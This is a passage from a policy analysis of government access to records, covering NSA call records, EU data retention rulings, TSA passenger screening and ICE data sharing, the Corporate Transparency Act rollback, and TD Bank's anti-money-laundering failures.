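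The Act barred the government from using this power to get location data, the content of calls, or customers' names, addresses and financial details. NSA's *UFA Civil Liberties and Privacy Report* describes the process and the safeguards the agency adopted for it.

If each number has 75 new contacts, as the Board assumed, a search reaches 5,700 numbers in two hops and about 427,000 in three. Moving from three hops to two therefore cut the reach of one search by a factor of 75. But the totals stayed large, according to annual transparency reports from the intelligence director's office.

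| Year | Targets | Call records the NSA received | Average per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million | 39.5 million |

The 2018 figure includes duplicates, as FCW, a trade publication on government technology, points out. One call can also produce several records, for instance when two companies each log it. The 434 million records involved about 19 million phone numbers, still more than a million for each target. Two hops can cover many numbers if a suspect has called a bank's helpline or a pizza chain, because the second hop then includes that firm's other callers.

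The government can therefore still build up a large store of records when companies keep them. Judges approved each search, but nearly all the people whose records the NSA received were not suspects.

### Bad records and the shutdown

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every call record it had received under the USA FREEDOM Act since 2015. Analysts had noticed irregularities in the data some phone companies sent, and the NSA found that it had received records it had no authority to have and could not separate them from the lawful ones.

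The two-hop design made such mistakes spread. If a company wrongly listed a number as one of the target's contacts, the NSA would then ask every company for that number's calls. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FCW that one bad record on the first hop could generate a huge number of bad ones on the second.

The NSA said that it had fixed the cause, but in October 2018 a company again sent records that the court's order did not cover. Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc, two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, noted that the errors recurred despite the agency's considerable effort. They pointed to the complexity of using companies' business records for intelligence. The NSA's old database drew on the same business records, so leaving them with the companies did not create that problem. But under the new system an error in a company's file could determine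 whose records the government received, whereas before it had received nearly everyone's.

The NSA stopped using the system in early 2019. The Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the power permanently. Congress extended it only to 15 March 2020, when it lapsed.

### What the replacement produced

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the replacement programme in a report released in February 2020. According to the report, the programme cost at least 100 million dollars, part of which went to the phone companies. Over about four years, the NSA used the records to write 15 intelligence reports, at a cost of nearly seven million dollars each. The agency told the Board that 15 was an extremely low number, and that it would expect thousands or tens of thousands of reports from a programme of similar length and cost.

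Of the 15 reports, one followed a machete attack that wounded four people in an Ohio restaurant, and two followed the Orlando nightclub shooting of June 2016. The rest covered people with suspected terrorist ties, such as a possible recruiter for Islamic State. The reports were mostly charts of a suspect's contacts.

The number of reports is a crude measure, because one good report can matter more than many others. The FBI's review of what it learned from them is more informative. Eleven of the 15 repeated what was already in its files, and two contained information it also obtained through other legal process. Of the remaining two, one helped the FBI vet a person it then decided not to investigate, and the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation. These findings are somewhat uncertain, because the reports mixed call records with data from other sources and the FBI had not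 recorded at the time whether they were useful.

For 13 of the 15 reports, the FBI already had the information or got it by other means, which is good evidence for ordinary access on demand. The FBI can get a suspect's direct contacts with a grand jury subpoena, then seek further orders as new names come up, although this is slower than a two-hop search.

The poor results don't show that company storage works worse than a central database, since the bulk programme had achieved little more. Phone records were also losing value. The NSA told the Board that they were unlikely to show a suspect's whole network because people also communicated in other ways. Two other members, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, thought the programme as run was not worth its cost, but that a well-designed one without some of the Act's limits might succeed. The results of the bulk and company-held programmes give little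 support to that hope.

### Europe's fight over retention

In Europe the dispute has been about whether governments may make phone companies keep the records at all. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the European Union adopted the Data Retention Directive in 2006. It required phone and internet companies to keep records for six months to two years showing who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of their communications. National authorities could obtain the records to investigate serious crime.

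Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the law in the Irish courts, and more than 11,000 people did so in Austria. In April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the EU's Court of Justice declared the directive invalid. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that retained records could help. But it held that keeping the records seriously interfered with the rights to privacy and data protection, whether or not an official ever looked at them, and that the directive went further than necessary. The directive covered everyone, including people with no conceivable link to crime, and it did not require approval from a court or independent body for access, or strong enough protection against theft. The later theft of AT&T's call records and the Salt Typhoon intrusions into US phone networks suggest that the concern about theft was reasonable.

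This is close to Thurgood Marshall's view, in his *Shultz* dissent, that the seizure happens when a bank makes the copy. But under *Smith v. Maryland*, an American caller has no constitutional claim over the numbers she dials at either stage. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board relied on *Smith* in its 2020 report to conclude that the replacement programme was constitutional.

Many European governments kept their own retention laws after 2014, and the Court has ruled on them repeatedly. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), it held that a country may not order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, though it may require retention for particular groups or places. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general retention for a limited period when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable.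 It also let governments require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses for a limited time to fight serious crime.

On the same day, in *Privacy International*, the Court considered a British law that let ministers order phone companies to send bulk data to the intelligence agencies. It held that EU law forbids such general transfers, even for national security. In an emergency, a European government may therefore order companies to keep everyone's phone records, but not to send them all to its intelligence agencies. The Court regards a central database as the greater intrusion.

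Governments have complained that these limits obstruct serious investigations. The Irish police used retained phone data to help convict Graham Dwyer of murder, and he argued that the Irish law that let companies keep it was unlawful. In 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that even murder does not justify retaining everyone's location data. Dwyer still lost his final appeal in 2024, because the Irish Supreme Court held that the evidence was admissible. A few months after its 2022 ruling, the Court of Justice also rejected Germany's much shorter retention periods of four weeks for location data and ten weeks for other traffic data.

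The Court has been more lenient about data that reveals less. In April 2024 it let France keep and use IP addresses to identify people suspected of illegally sharing copyrighted files. The companies must store the addresses separately from other data, so that officials cannot build a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The European Commission reopened the question of EU data retention rules in 2025. In June it published a roadmap on police access to data, in which it promised to assess whether new rules are needed, and it held a public consultation that closed in September. Police forces want common rules because companies in one member state may have deleted a suspect's records while companies in another still have them. Under the existing rulings, a new law could probably require companies to keep subscriber details and IP addresses for everyone, but call and location records only for particular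 people or places, or during a serious threat to national security.

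## Why did governments take passenger screening over from the airlines?

Congress moved phone records out of a government database and back to the companies, but airline passenger checks moved in the opposite direction. After September 11, the US government sent its lists of suspects to the airlines, which checked their passengers against them. Since 2009 the government has required airlines to send it passenger details and has done the checking itself.

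### What a booking record contains

If the woman who wired money to her cousin in Portugal flies to Lisbon to see him, her booking creates a passenger name record (PNR), the file an airline holds on a traveller. Airlines keep these files in their reservation and check-in systems for commercial reasons, according to The Brussels Times' *EU expands Passenger Name Record data-sharing to Iceland and Switzerland*. The file can contain her name, itinerary, contact details and payment information, according to Teige (2026) in *Iceland Extends Airport Booking Data Collection*. Envoy Global's *Canada* also lists the traveller's seat and number of bags among the contents. The file can also name the people travelling with her and include staff remarks, so a request for a wheelchair or a kosher meal may indicate her health or religion.

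Passport data is much narrower than a booking record. It establishes who a passenger is, using details a government has already checked, such as full name, date of birth, nationality and passport number. Nobody verifies most of a booking record, but it can link a passenger to other people. For example, it may show that two passengers who claim not to know each other paid with the same card. Passport data is therefore most useful for finding people the government already suspects, while booking records can also help it find people it has never heard of.

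The US collects both kinds of data for international flights, and a smaller set for checking passengers against terrorist lists. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, runs these checks through a program called Secure Flight. TSA's *Secure Flight Program* (2008), the rule that created the program, specifies what data airlines must send.

| Detail | Booking record | Passport data for border officers | Secure Flight data |
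|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date of birth and gender | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Passport number | Not always | Yes | If the airline has it |
| Citizenship | Not always | Yes | No |
| Flights and dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Address during a US visit | Not always | For most foreign visitors | No |
| Phone, email and payment | Usually | No | No |
| Seat, bags and companions | Usually | No | No |

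The last two sets also include a reference number for the booking, which could help an official find the fuller file.

### When airlines did the checking

On September 11 the government's no-fly list had 12 names, while the State Department had a list of about 60,000 known or suspected terrorists. After the attacks, TSA ordered airlines to compare every passenger with two lists. People on the No Fly List could not board, and people on the Selectee List had to go through extra screening. The government sent the airlines copies of both lists, and each airline ran the comparison in its own way.

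The results varied by airline. GAO found in 2008 that some airlines looked only for exact matches, while others also looked for similar names. A suspect whose ticket said "Mohamed" instead of "Muhammad" might therefore have boarded with one airline but not another. TSA set no minimum standard for matching similar names until April of that year.

The airlines also stopped the wrong people. They didn't need a date of birth to sell a domestic ticket, so they often had only a name to compare with the watch list. In 2004 Senator Edward Kennedy told a hearing that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because his name resembled one on a list. He got the problem fixed by calling senior officials, which most travellers can't do.

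Secrecy was a harder problem, because the lists could leak from any airline that held them. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the government was leaving some suspects off the lists because private firms and foreign countries would see the lists. It recommended that TSA do the matching itself, using the government's larger set of watch lists. Congress required this in December 2004.

### CAPPS II

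In the late 1990s, airlines began using a system called CAPPS, which selected passengers for extra checks based on their booking details. It flagged several of the September 11 hijackers, but this affected only how their checked luggage was handled.

Under the proposed successor, CAPPS II, airlines would have sent the government each passenger's name, address, phone number and date of birth. Commercial data companies would have helped confirm that the person was real, and the government would then have given each passenger a risk score. Passengers with high scores might have faced extra screening or a police interview even if they weren't on any list.

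CAPPS II was unpopular with the public. In September 2003 JetBlue admitted that it had given about five million passenger itineraries to a contractor working on an army project, which made people less willing to trust airlines or the government with more data. In February 2004 GAO found that TSA had fully addressed only one of the eight issues Congress had told it to resolve, which included accuracy, security and a way for passengers to appeal. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, abandoned the plan that summer and began work on Secure Flight in August.

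### How Secure Flight works

The airline must collect the woman's full name, date of birth and gender, and send them to TSA about 72 hours before departure, or as soon as it has them if she books later. TSA's software compares her details with the watch list and a list of people the government has already cleared. TSA then tells the airline to issue an ordinary boarding pass, mark her for extra screening, or withhold the pass for now.

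In the last case a TSA analyst reviews the possible match, using classified databases if necessary. The analyst can ask the Terrorist Screening Center, the FBI body that maintains the watch list, to confirm it. If doubt remains, the passenger has to show identification at the airport. A passenger stopped by mistake can apply to DHS for a number to include in later bookings, so that the software recognises her.

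TSA took over the domestic checks in stages from January 2009. The border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), had already begun checking international passengers, and by November 2010 TSA had taken over that work too.

Secure Flight counts as a central database because it receives records about everyone who flies, before anyone suspects them. But TSA deletes most of these records quickly. Under the retention schedule it adopted with the rule, it has seven days after a trip to delete the records of passengers who don't match the watch list. It keeps possible matches for seven years and confirmed ones for 99. GAO (2014) found that TSA documented the scheduled destruction of passenger data but had no comprehensive way to track other privacy decisions.

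### Did the matching improve?

TSA (2008) reasonably expected far fewer misidentifications. There are about 20,000 possible birth dates across 55 years, so an exact date of birth would rule out all but roughly one in 20,000 strangers who share a suspect's name. If the list gives only a year of birth, about one in 55 would remain. But airlines could have made the same comparison if TSA had required them to collect dates of birth, so part of the expected gain came from better data and didn't depend on who ran the search.

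When governments took over the search, they checked every passenger with the same software and the same list of cleared people. They also provided a review by analysts with access to classified records, which the airlines could not have done.

Officials learn of false matches because passengers complain, but they may never learn of a missed match, because the suspect boards the flight as normal. GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) found that TSA had no measure of how often its system made matching errors, and no timely and reliable record even of the misses it knew about. According to GAO, DHS later set up a way to record those misses. The public version of the 2014 audit leaves out details of how well the system identifies people, because officials considered them sensitive, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much better TSA is at matching than the airlines were.

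Screening can also fail when the matching is correct. GAO found that checkpoint staff made errors in carrying out Secure Flight's decisions between May 2012 and February 2014, and that TSA did not systematically study the causes. In 2009, GAO had warned that a suspect could book under a false name and get through with a fake document in that name, a problem that moving the matching to the government does not solve.

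TSA has also used the system for more than checking the original two lists. After a man tried to blow up a flight to Detroit in December 2009, TSA began using risk criteria to select passengers who might not be on any watch list. In 2011 it added other names from the government's main terrorist database, as the 9/11 Commission had wanted, and launched PreCheck, a programme that gives low-risk travellers faster screening. It later began scoring travellers to find more people for PreCheck. The plan to score each traveller had been one of the main objections to CAPPS II, but TSA uses these scores to decide who gets lighter screening.

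### Send the list or send the passengers?

Under the old system, the government gave airlines the names of people it suspected and learned only about passengers who matched. With Secure Flight, the government learns who is flying, and the airlines learn little about the list. Section 314(a) searches in banking still work the old way, with FinCEN sending suspects' names to the banks.

The difference makes some sense. Banks have two weeks to answer, while an airline may have an hour. A wrong match usually does a bank customer no immediate harm, because an investigator still has to get a legal order for the account, but it can make a traveller miss a flight. Moving the search to the government also requires less disclosure for flights. TSA needs a few details about each traveller for a few days, but FinCEN would need a continually updated list of every bank customer in the country.

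Keeping the list inside the government is safer only if copies don't get out. In January 2023 a Swiss hacker found a 2019 copy of the No Fly List on an unsecured server belonging to CommuteAir, a small US airline. It had more than 1.5 million entries, many of them aliases or variant spellings. TSA had taken over the matching almost a decade before 2019, yet an airline still held a copy of the list that the change should have kept secret.

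A technique called private set intersection could in principle avoid the choice. It lets two parties find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. But it works best on exact matches, and misspelt names were one of the main reasons governments took screening over from the airlines.

### Booking records that cross the Atlantic

Since shortly after September 11, the US has also required airlines on international flights to give border officers access to their booking records. European airlines that complied risked breaking European data protection law, which restricts sending personal data abroad. The EU and the US made an agreement in 2004, but the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decisions behind it in 2006 because they rested on the wrong legal basis.

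The current agreement, from 2012, lets DHS keep booking records in an active database for five years, with names and contact details masked after the first six months. DHS can then move the records to a dormant database, with tighter rules on access, for up to ten more years, after which it must permanently anonymize them. If the woman flies to Lisbon and back, TSA's record of her trip should be deleted within days, but the border agency may keep her booking details for 15 years.

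The EU adopted a similar system in a 2016 directive. Airlines must send booking records for flights into and out of the EU to a special police unit in each member state, and governments may include flights within the EU. The units check the records against police databases and against patterns that might indicate terrorism or serious crime. The directive let the units keep the records for five years, with identifying details masked after six months.

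The Court of Justice has since limited both kinds of arrangement. In 2017 it considered a draft agreement that would have let Canada keep European passengers' records for five years. It accepted that Canada could use everyone's records to check people on arrival and during their stay, subject to safeguards. Once a passenger had left, Canada could keep the records only if there was objective evidence that the person might pose a risk, which is not the case for most visitors.

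In 2022 the Court upheld the 2016 directive in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case from Belgium, but interpreted it narrowly. Governments can keep everyone's records for six months, and after that only those of people with an objective link to terrorism or serious crime. They can apply the directive to all flights within the EU only when they face a real terrorist threat, and must otherwise choose particular routes or airports. The Court also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria, partly because nobody could explain why it had picked someone.

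A person must check each automated match before officials act on it. The Court cited European Commission figures showing that at least five in six of the people the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were wrongly matched. That is a high error rate for a system that had already searched everyone, but the wrong matches are a fairly small burden if the reviews are careful.

The 2012 agreement with the US is hard to reconcile with these rulings, because it allows long retention of records about people who have done nothing suspicious. It remains in place, as do agreements with countries including Australia, the UK and Canada. Agreements with Iceland and Switzerland have recently come into force, and The Brussels Times reports that the EU Council authorised one with South Korea in October 2026. Before the Icelandic agreement took effect on 1 December, some European airlines refused to hand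 over records because they thought they had no legal authority to share them, according to Teige.

### From terrorists to deportations

In May 2025 TSA signed an agreement to share passenger information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It became public only in July 2026, after the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) obtained it through a lawsuit. The agreement cites the Secure Flight rule as TSA's legal basis. Under the agreement, ICE will store the data in its own repository, so TSA's deletion schedule would not necessarily remove ICE's copy. DHS blacked out almost all of the appendices that list the data.

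TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, had told a House committee in January that TSA didn't send the information to ICE but helped ICE check against it, according to FedScoop's *TSA official clarifies passenger data-sharing protocols with ICE*. She argued that TSA could lawfully share information within DHS, which includes both agencies. The agreement is hard to reconcile with her first claim. Her second claim matters more, because if it is right, no judge or company has to approve the sharing.

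Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* summarises press accounts of TSA sharing passenger records with ICE. The *New York Times* reported that TSA was sending ICE a list of travellers several times a week, which ICE could compare with its records of people under deportation orders. Reuters reported that TSA had supplied records on more than 31,000 travellers by February 2026, leading to more than 800 arrests, or about one for every 39 travellers. A former ICE official said three quarters of the flagged cases in his region ended in an arrest, so the 31,000 may include many people ICE never tried to find.

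ICE has since expanded its targets beyond people with deportation orders. ABC News' *Federal immigration authorities targeting airports for arrests* (2026) describes an immigration memo about arresting people who had overstayed their visas, and a document that records at least 27 such arrests. An immigration lawyer told ABC that some of those detained had valid work permits. DHS says that people in the country illegally should fly only to leave it, and ICE could already arrest many of them elsewhere, but the passengers had given their details for terrorism screening.

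The 2008 rule allowed TSA to compare passengers with law enforcement databases, but only "when warranted by security considerations", such as a threat to a particular route. Routine immigration enforcement is a different purpose. If airlines still did the matching, ICE would have had to send them its own list or get an order for their records, so at least one company would have known. In August 2026 Representative Rashida Tlaib introduced a bill to stop the sharing, according to her office's *Rep. Tlaib introduces bill to stop data sharing between TSA and ICE* (2026).

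### Tickets for sale

Company-held travel records were no better protected. The Airlines Reporting Corporation (ARC), which several large airlines own, processes tickets that travel agencies sell. According to Truthout's *Airlines Collect Passenger Data and Sell It to ICE, Other Federal Agencies*, ARC also sold government agencies access to more than a billion records, which covered 39 months of past and future travel and could be searched by name or credit card. If the woman had booked her Lisbon flight through a travel agency, an official could have found the booking in ARC's records without sending her airline a legal order.

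Federal agencies have had contracts with ARC since at least 2017, when the Defense Department signed one, according to Truthdig's *The Airline Industry Is Selling Your Data to ICE*. Later customers included the FBI, the Securities and Exchange Commission and several parts of DHS. ARC told agencies not to reveal where the data came from, according to 404 Media's *Airlines Don't Want You to Know They Sold Your Flight Data*, so travellers had little chance of finding out.

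The Fourth Amendment may not help her either, because ARC sold the data willingly. According to a letter to the airlines from Senator Wyden's office, the Internal Revenue Service searched the database without warrants, then asked its lawyers to review whether buying such data could count as a search. The lawmakers who signed the letter urged the airlines, which have seats on ARC's board, to shut the programme down.

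Migrant Insider's *Airlines Will Stop Selling Passenger Data to ICE* reports that ARC's chief executive told congressional staff in late 2025 that the programme would end that year. The airlines risked losing customers and gave way within months of the first press reports. TSA's agreement with ICE has no end date, and its passengers can't switch to another agency.

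## What happened when the US built a central database of company owners?

The US government opened a central database of company owners in January 2024 and exempted US companies from it fifteen months later. In August 2026 it announced that it would delete most of the data it had collected. By contrast, the government kept passenger screening after taking it over from the airlines.

### Owners' names in bank files

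People create US companies by filing papers with a state, and states have generally not asked who the owners are. An investigator who looked up a company might find only its name, an address and an agent who receives its legal papers.

Since 2018, US banks have had to ask corporate customers to name their owners, but only those with at least 25 per cent of the company, along with one person who runs it.

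Suppose the builder who received the woman's 4,500 dollars trades through a company that five partners own equally. Each has 20 per cent, so the bank only has to record the one who manages it. The bank can usually take the company's word about its owners, so a launderer can name a cousin as the owner. If the company has no US bank account, because it only holds property or rents computing power and pays from abroad, no US bank will ask who owns it.

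The investigator must also find the right bank. Two county prosecutors argue that without a central database they have to subpoena one bank after another, and that the banks' answers are often incomplete or inaccurate, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Finding the bank is easier in major laundering cases, where FinCEN can ask thousands of banks about a name under section 314(a). But that power doesn't cover wage theft or ordinary fraud unless money laundering is involved.

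Congress had a similar concern about companies that own other companies. It found that criminals stacked them across several secretive countries, so each set of ownership records led an investigator only to another company. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, McArthur and colleagues, 2026), the government's defence of the law in the Supreme Court, quotes a finding that compares these structures to Russian nesting dolls.

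### What the Corporate Transparency Act required

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto of the bill. The Act required companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN. It covered companies created by filing papers with a state, and foreign companies registered to do business in one.

According to GAO, the Act exempted 23 categories of company, largely because they were already regulated by federal or state authorities or reported similar information elsewhere. One category was companies with more than 20 full-time US employees, more than $5 million in US sales and a US office. The reporting duty therefore fell mostly on small businesses. This was deliberate, because shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, rarely have that many employees, but it meant that ordinary businesses such as family bakeries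 also had to file.

A company had to give the legal name, date of birth, address and passport or driving licence number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who held at least 25 per cent of the company or had "substantial control" over it. Unlike the bank rule, this rule didn't limit the number of controllers, so if the builder's partners ran the company together, it would have to list all five. Companies formed from 2024 also had to give the same details for the person who filed their registration papers. Companies had to report changes, and anyone who wilfully broke the rules risked fines and prison.

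The public could not see the database. Federal law enforcement, national security and intelligence agencies could search it once FinCEN had approved them, but state and local police first needed a court's authorisation. Banks could look up a customer only with the customer's consent. A city detective therefore had more difficulty getting records from the central database than from a bank, where a subpoena was usually enough.

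FinCEN expected about 32.6 million companies to file, according to Sidley (2026). FinCEN estimated that filing would cost them around 9 billion dollars a year, or roughly 275 dollars each. Annual costs would be higher at first. 26 states opposing the Act cited FinCEN's estimate of more than 150 million hours and nearly 30 billion dollars over the first two years, according to West Virginia Press Association's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*.

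Like the banks, FinCEN relied largely on companies to tell the truth about their owners. A launderer willing to falsely name his cousin as the owner to a bank could do the same to FinCEN, though he would then risk prosecution under the Act.

### Fifteen months of filing

Companies that existed when filing began in 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to report. Opponents had already sued, and judges disagreed. An Alabama judge found the Act unconstitutional in March 2024, reasoning that filing incorporation papers is not commercial activity that Congress can regulate. In September an Oregon judge refused to block the Act for a group of business owners because he thought they would probably lose, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Corporate Transparency Act Survives Early Enforcement Challenge* (2024).

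Neither ruling affected most companies, but in December a Texas judge blocked the reporting deadline nationwide in a case brought by the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby. Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026), written for truck drivers who own their vehicles, recounts the orders that followed.

| Date | What happened | Did most US companies have to file? |
|---|---|---|
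| 3 December 2024 | The Texas judge blocked the Act nationwide | No |
| 23 December 2024 | An appeals court lifted the block | Yes |
| 26 December 2024 | Other judges on the same court restored it | No |
| 23 January 2025 | The Supreme Court paused the block, but a second Texas judge's order stayed in force | No |
| 18 February 2025 | The second judge lifted his order | Yes, by a new deadline in March |
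| 2 March 2025 | The Treasury said it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or companies | On paper only |
| 26 March 2025 | FinCEN's interim rule exempted all US companies | No |

A comedian asked Elon Musk, then a leading figure in the administration's cost-cutting programme, to get the rule scrapped. Musk replied "I can look into it", and the Treasury made its March announcement the next day. Democrats in Congress have suggested that the exchange prompted the decision. The Treasury did not answer CBS's questions about whether Musk had contacted it.

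By then US companies had filed about 15 million reports, less than half the number FinCEN expected. The database was never complete, and companies whose owners had something to hide were probably more likely to be missing, since those owners had the most reason to delay filing.

No appeals court ruled on the Act itself until December 2025, when the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed the Alabama judge. It held that Congress could regulate anonymous company dealings because of their combined effect on interstate commerce. It also held that the reports did not violate the Fourth Amendment, because they were uniform, limited, and no more detailed than the cash reports the Supreme Court had upheld in *Shultz*.

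The challengers replied that *Shultz* concerned certain bank transactions, whereas this law reached tens of millions of businesses. The Eleventh Circuit considered the Act as Congress wrote it, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality Of Corporate Transparency Act*, so its ruling supports a database of that size. But the challengers had claimed the Act was invalid in every use, which is very hard to prove, so a company might still do better with a narrower claim.

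The Supreme Court declined to hear that case and another on 5 October 2026, according to *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* (Pinner, 2026). The government had asked the Court not to take the Eleventh Circuit case, defending the Act but arguing that it no longer applied to the people suing.

### How much investigators used it

FinCEN opened the database to six federal law enforcement agencies in a 2024 pilot. By late October four of them, including the FBI and the IRS's criminal investigators, had completed the paperwork. About 100 of their staff had access and had run nearly 1,700 searches, according to GAO.

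Searches fell sharply that month and generally stayed low through March 2026, and three agencies left the pilot. FinCEN blamed lawsuits, changes to the programme and the interim rule. But the fall began five months before the interim rule, so the rule can't explain it, and the first nationwide court order came after the fall had begun, in December. The agencies may have found too little in the database because most companies had not yet had to join it.

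The other phases barely started. FinCEN was processing requests from 22 more federal agencies in August 2025 but largely paused that work in December, according to Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* (2026). Banks were due to get access last but never did. The pilot is therefore poor evidence about what a complete database would have achieved.

### The final rule

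On 11 August 2026 FinCEN announced a final rule that made the exemption permanent, which took effect three days later. The rule relies on a clause in the Act that lets the Treasury secretary exempt any class of company if reporting "would not serve the public interest" and would not be highly useful to national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The attorney general and the homeland security secretary must agree, and both did.

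Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to file, and they need to name only their foreign owners. If all the owners are American, the company names none, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026). A newly registered company has 30 days to report. FinCEN expects the rule to cover about 28,000 companies in its first year and to cost a total of about $22 million a year.

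The Treasury kept this part because it considers foreign companies with foreign owners a greater risk. But US companies are exempt whoever owns them, so a foreign owner who wants to stay hidden can form a company in Delaware instead of registering a foreign one, and have nothing to report. The states now suing over the rule make a similar point about foreign companies that set up American subsidiaries. This gap is a strong reason to doubt the Treasury's claim that the rollback doesn't compromise national security.

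### The case for and against

Supporters of the rollback argue first that millions of owners with nothing to hide had to learn a new federal form, under threat of penalties, to expose a much smaller number of criminals. The Treasury concluded that "indiscriminate collection" of owners' details would not give law enforcement highly valuable information. But the average cost per company was modest, and companies whose owners didn't change would rarely have had to file again.

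The privacy objection applies to any central database. The Center for Individual Rights' *Small Business Owners Ask Supreme Court to Hear Challenge to Orwellian Law* gives the example of a family dairy farm that had to register its owners in a federal law enforcement database although nobody suspected them of anything. According to Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act Challenges Still Pending as SCOTUS Term Wraps Up*, some states also argue that the federal government should not regulate companies' internal affairs because companies are created under state law.

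The prosecutors who sued in November 2026, from Hennepin County, Minnesota, and Pima County, Arizona, answer that the information is useful because the government collects it "before the need for it arises". They can't know in advance which companies they will investigate. This is the usual argument for a central database, but it is stronger for ownership than for phone calls. An owner's name reveals much less about private life than a list of everyone the owner has called, and if a company had no duty to record its owners, investigators may later find no record to request.

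Police and prosecutors' groups supported the original rule, as did banks, according to American Banker's *CTA rollback takes away key AML tool for banks*. Banks hoped to check customers' answers about ownership against the database. The American Bankers Association now says banks alone can't carry the burden of identifying owners, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). In May 2026 GAO recommended that the Treasury work out how to fill the gap in ownership information.

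Banks still have to collect owners' details, which FinCEN calls an important control (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). The US therefore relies again on the bank-held records whose weaknesses led Congress to pass the Act.

### Deleting the records

FinCEN plans to remove the details of US companies and people from the database all at once. It will identify the people mostly by whether they filed a US passport or driving licence, and it will not confirm individual deletions. Any details of US persons in reports filed after 10 February 2027 will stay.

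More than 100 trade associations had asked for the data to be deleted. NFIB's *100 groups urge deleting sensitive data* (2026) says that the government collected the data unconstitutionally and that leaving it in a federal database puts owners at risk of a breach. The constitutional claim is weak, because the only appeals court to rule had upheld the Act two months earlier. The breach argument is much stronger, because if the Treasury is right that the records aren't highly useful, it has little reason to keep storing millions of people's identity details.

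Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon on 27 October 2026 to restore the reporting duty and stop the deletion of reports already filed. They argue that Congress never authorised an exemption for more than 99.9 per cent of the companies covered, and that destroying the reports would break federal record-keeping law. It was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun deleting them, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026).

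Weissinger and McClanahan (2026) point out in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that a later administration could bring back reporting for US companies, because Congress hasn't repealed the Act. If the deletion goes ahead, that administration would have to collect all the data again. New reports would show current owners, so an investigator tracing a payment from 2024 might never learn who owned the company then. Even without the deletion, the old reports are becoming less useful, because US companies haven't had to update them since March 2025.

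A central database is easier to erase than records spread across thousands of banks. FinCEN can delete its database in one operation, but even if it abolished the bank rule, the ownership forms already in banks' files would not disappear immediately.

### Public registers in Britain and the EU

The UK went further than the US and made its register public. Since 2016 most British companies have had to report anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of their shares or votes, or otherwise controls them. Anyone can look up this information for free on the website of Companies House, the government's company registrar.

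Public access didn't make the register accurate. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 listed owners who were apparently under two years old. Many of these were probably typing errors, but Companies House had little power to question the information it received. Parliament gave it that power in 2023, and in November 2025 Companies House began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities.

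In 2018 the European Union ordered its members to open their ownership registers to the public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg, holding that it seriously interfered with owners' privacy and went further than was necessary to fight money laundering. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, quickly closed their registers to the public. The Court did not object to governments holding the information, so the ruling would not have barred a closed database like FinCEN's. Under the EU's 2024 directive, journalists and campaign groups that work on money laundering can still get access, because the law presumes they have a legitimate interest.

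## What happens when firms fail to keep records or report?

A legal order for a company owner's name or a customer's payments gets investigators nothing if the firm never made the record, and a firm can report suspicious activity only if someone there looks for it. TD Bank, Binance and Danske Bank each had such failures on a very large scale.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, run an inadequate compliance programme and file inaccurate currency transaction reports (CTRs). As far as the charges show, it kept most of the payment records the law required, and its main failure was not examining them.

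Large banks use software that checks payments against a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches. Analysts then decide whether to file a suspicious activity report. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), the bank's software ignored most cheques, transfers between TD accounts and domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries salaries and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it left 92 per cent of transactions by number and 74 per cent by value unchecked, a total of 18.3 trillion dollars. Most of that was probably ordinary wages and bills, so the total is a poor measure of how much criminal money passed through, but the bank had no way of telling which payments were criminal.

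The remaining monitoring was badly out of date. From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no scenarios and removed at least nine. In 2017 it began offering Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone, and in 2020 it began checking Zelle payments with two scenarios written for wire transfers. These raised an alert only when a customer received about $10,000, or sent about $9,000, within five days. Zelle limited customers to $10,000 in 30 days, so the scenarios could hardly ever raise one.

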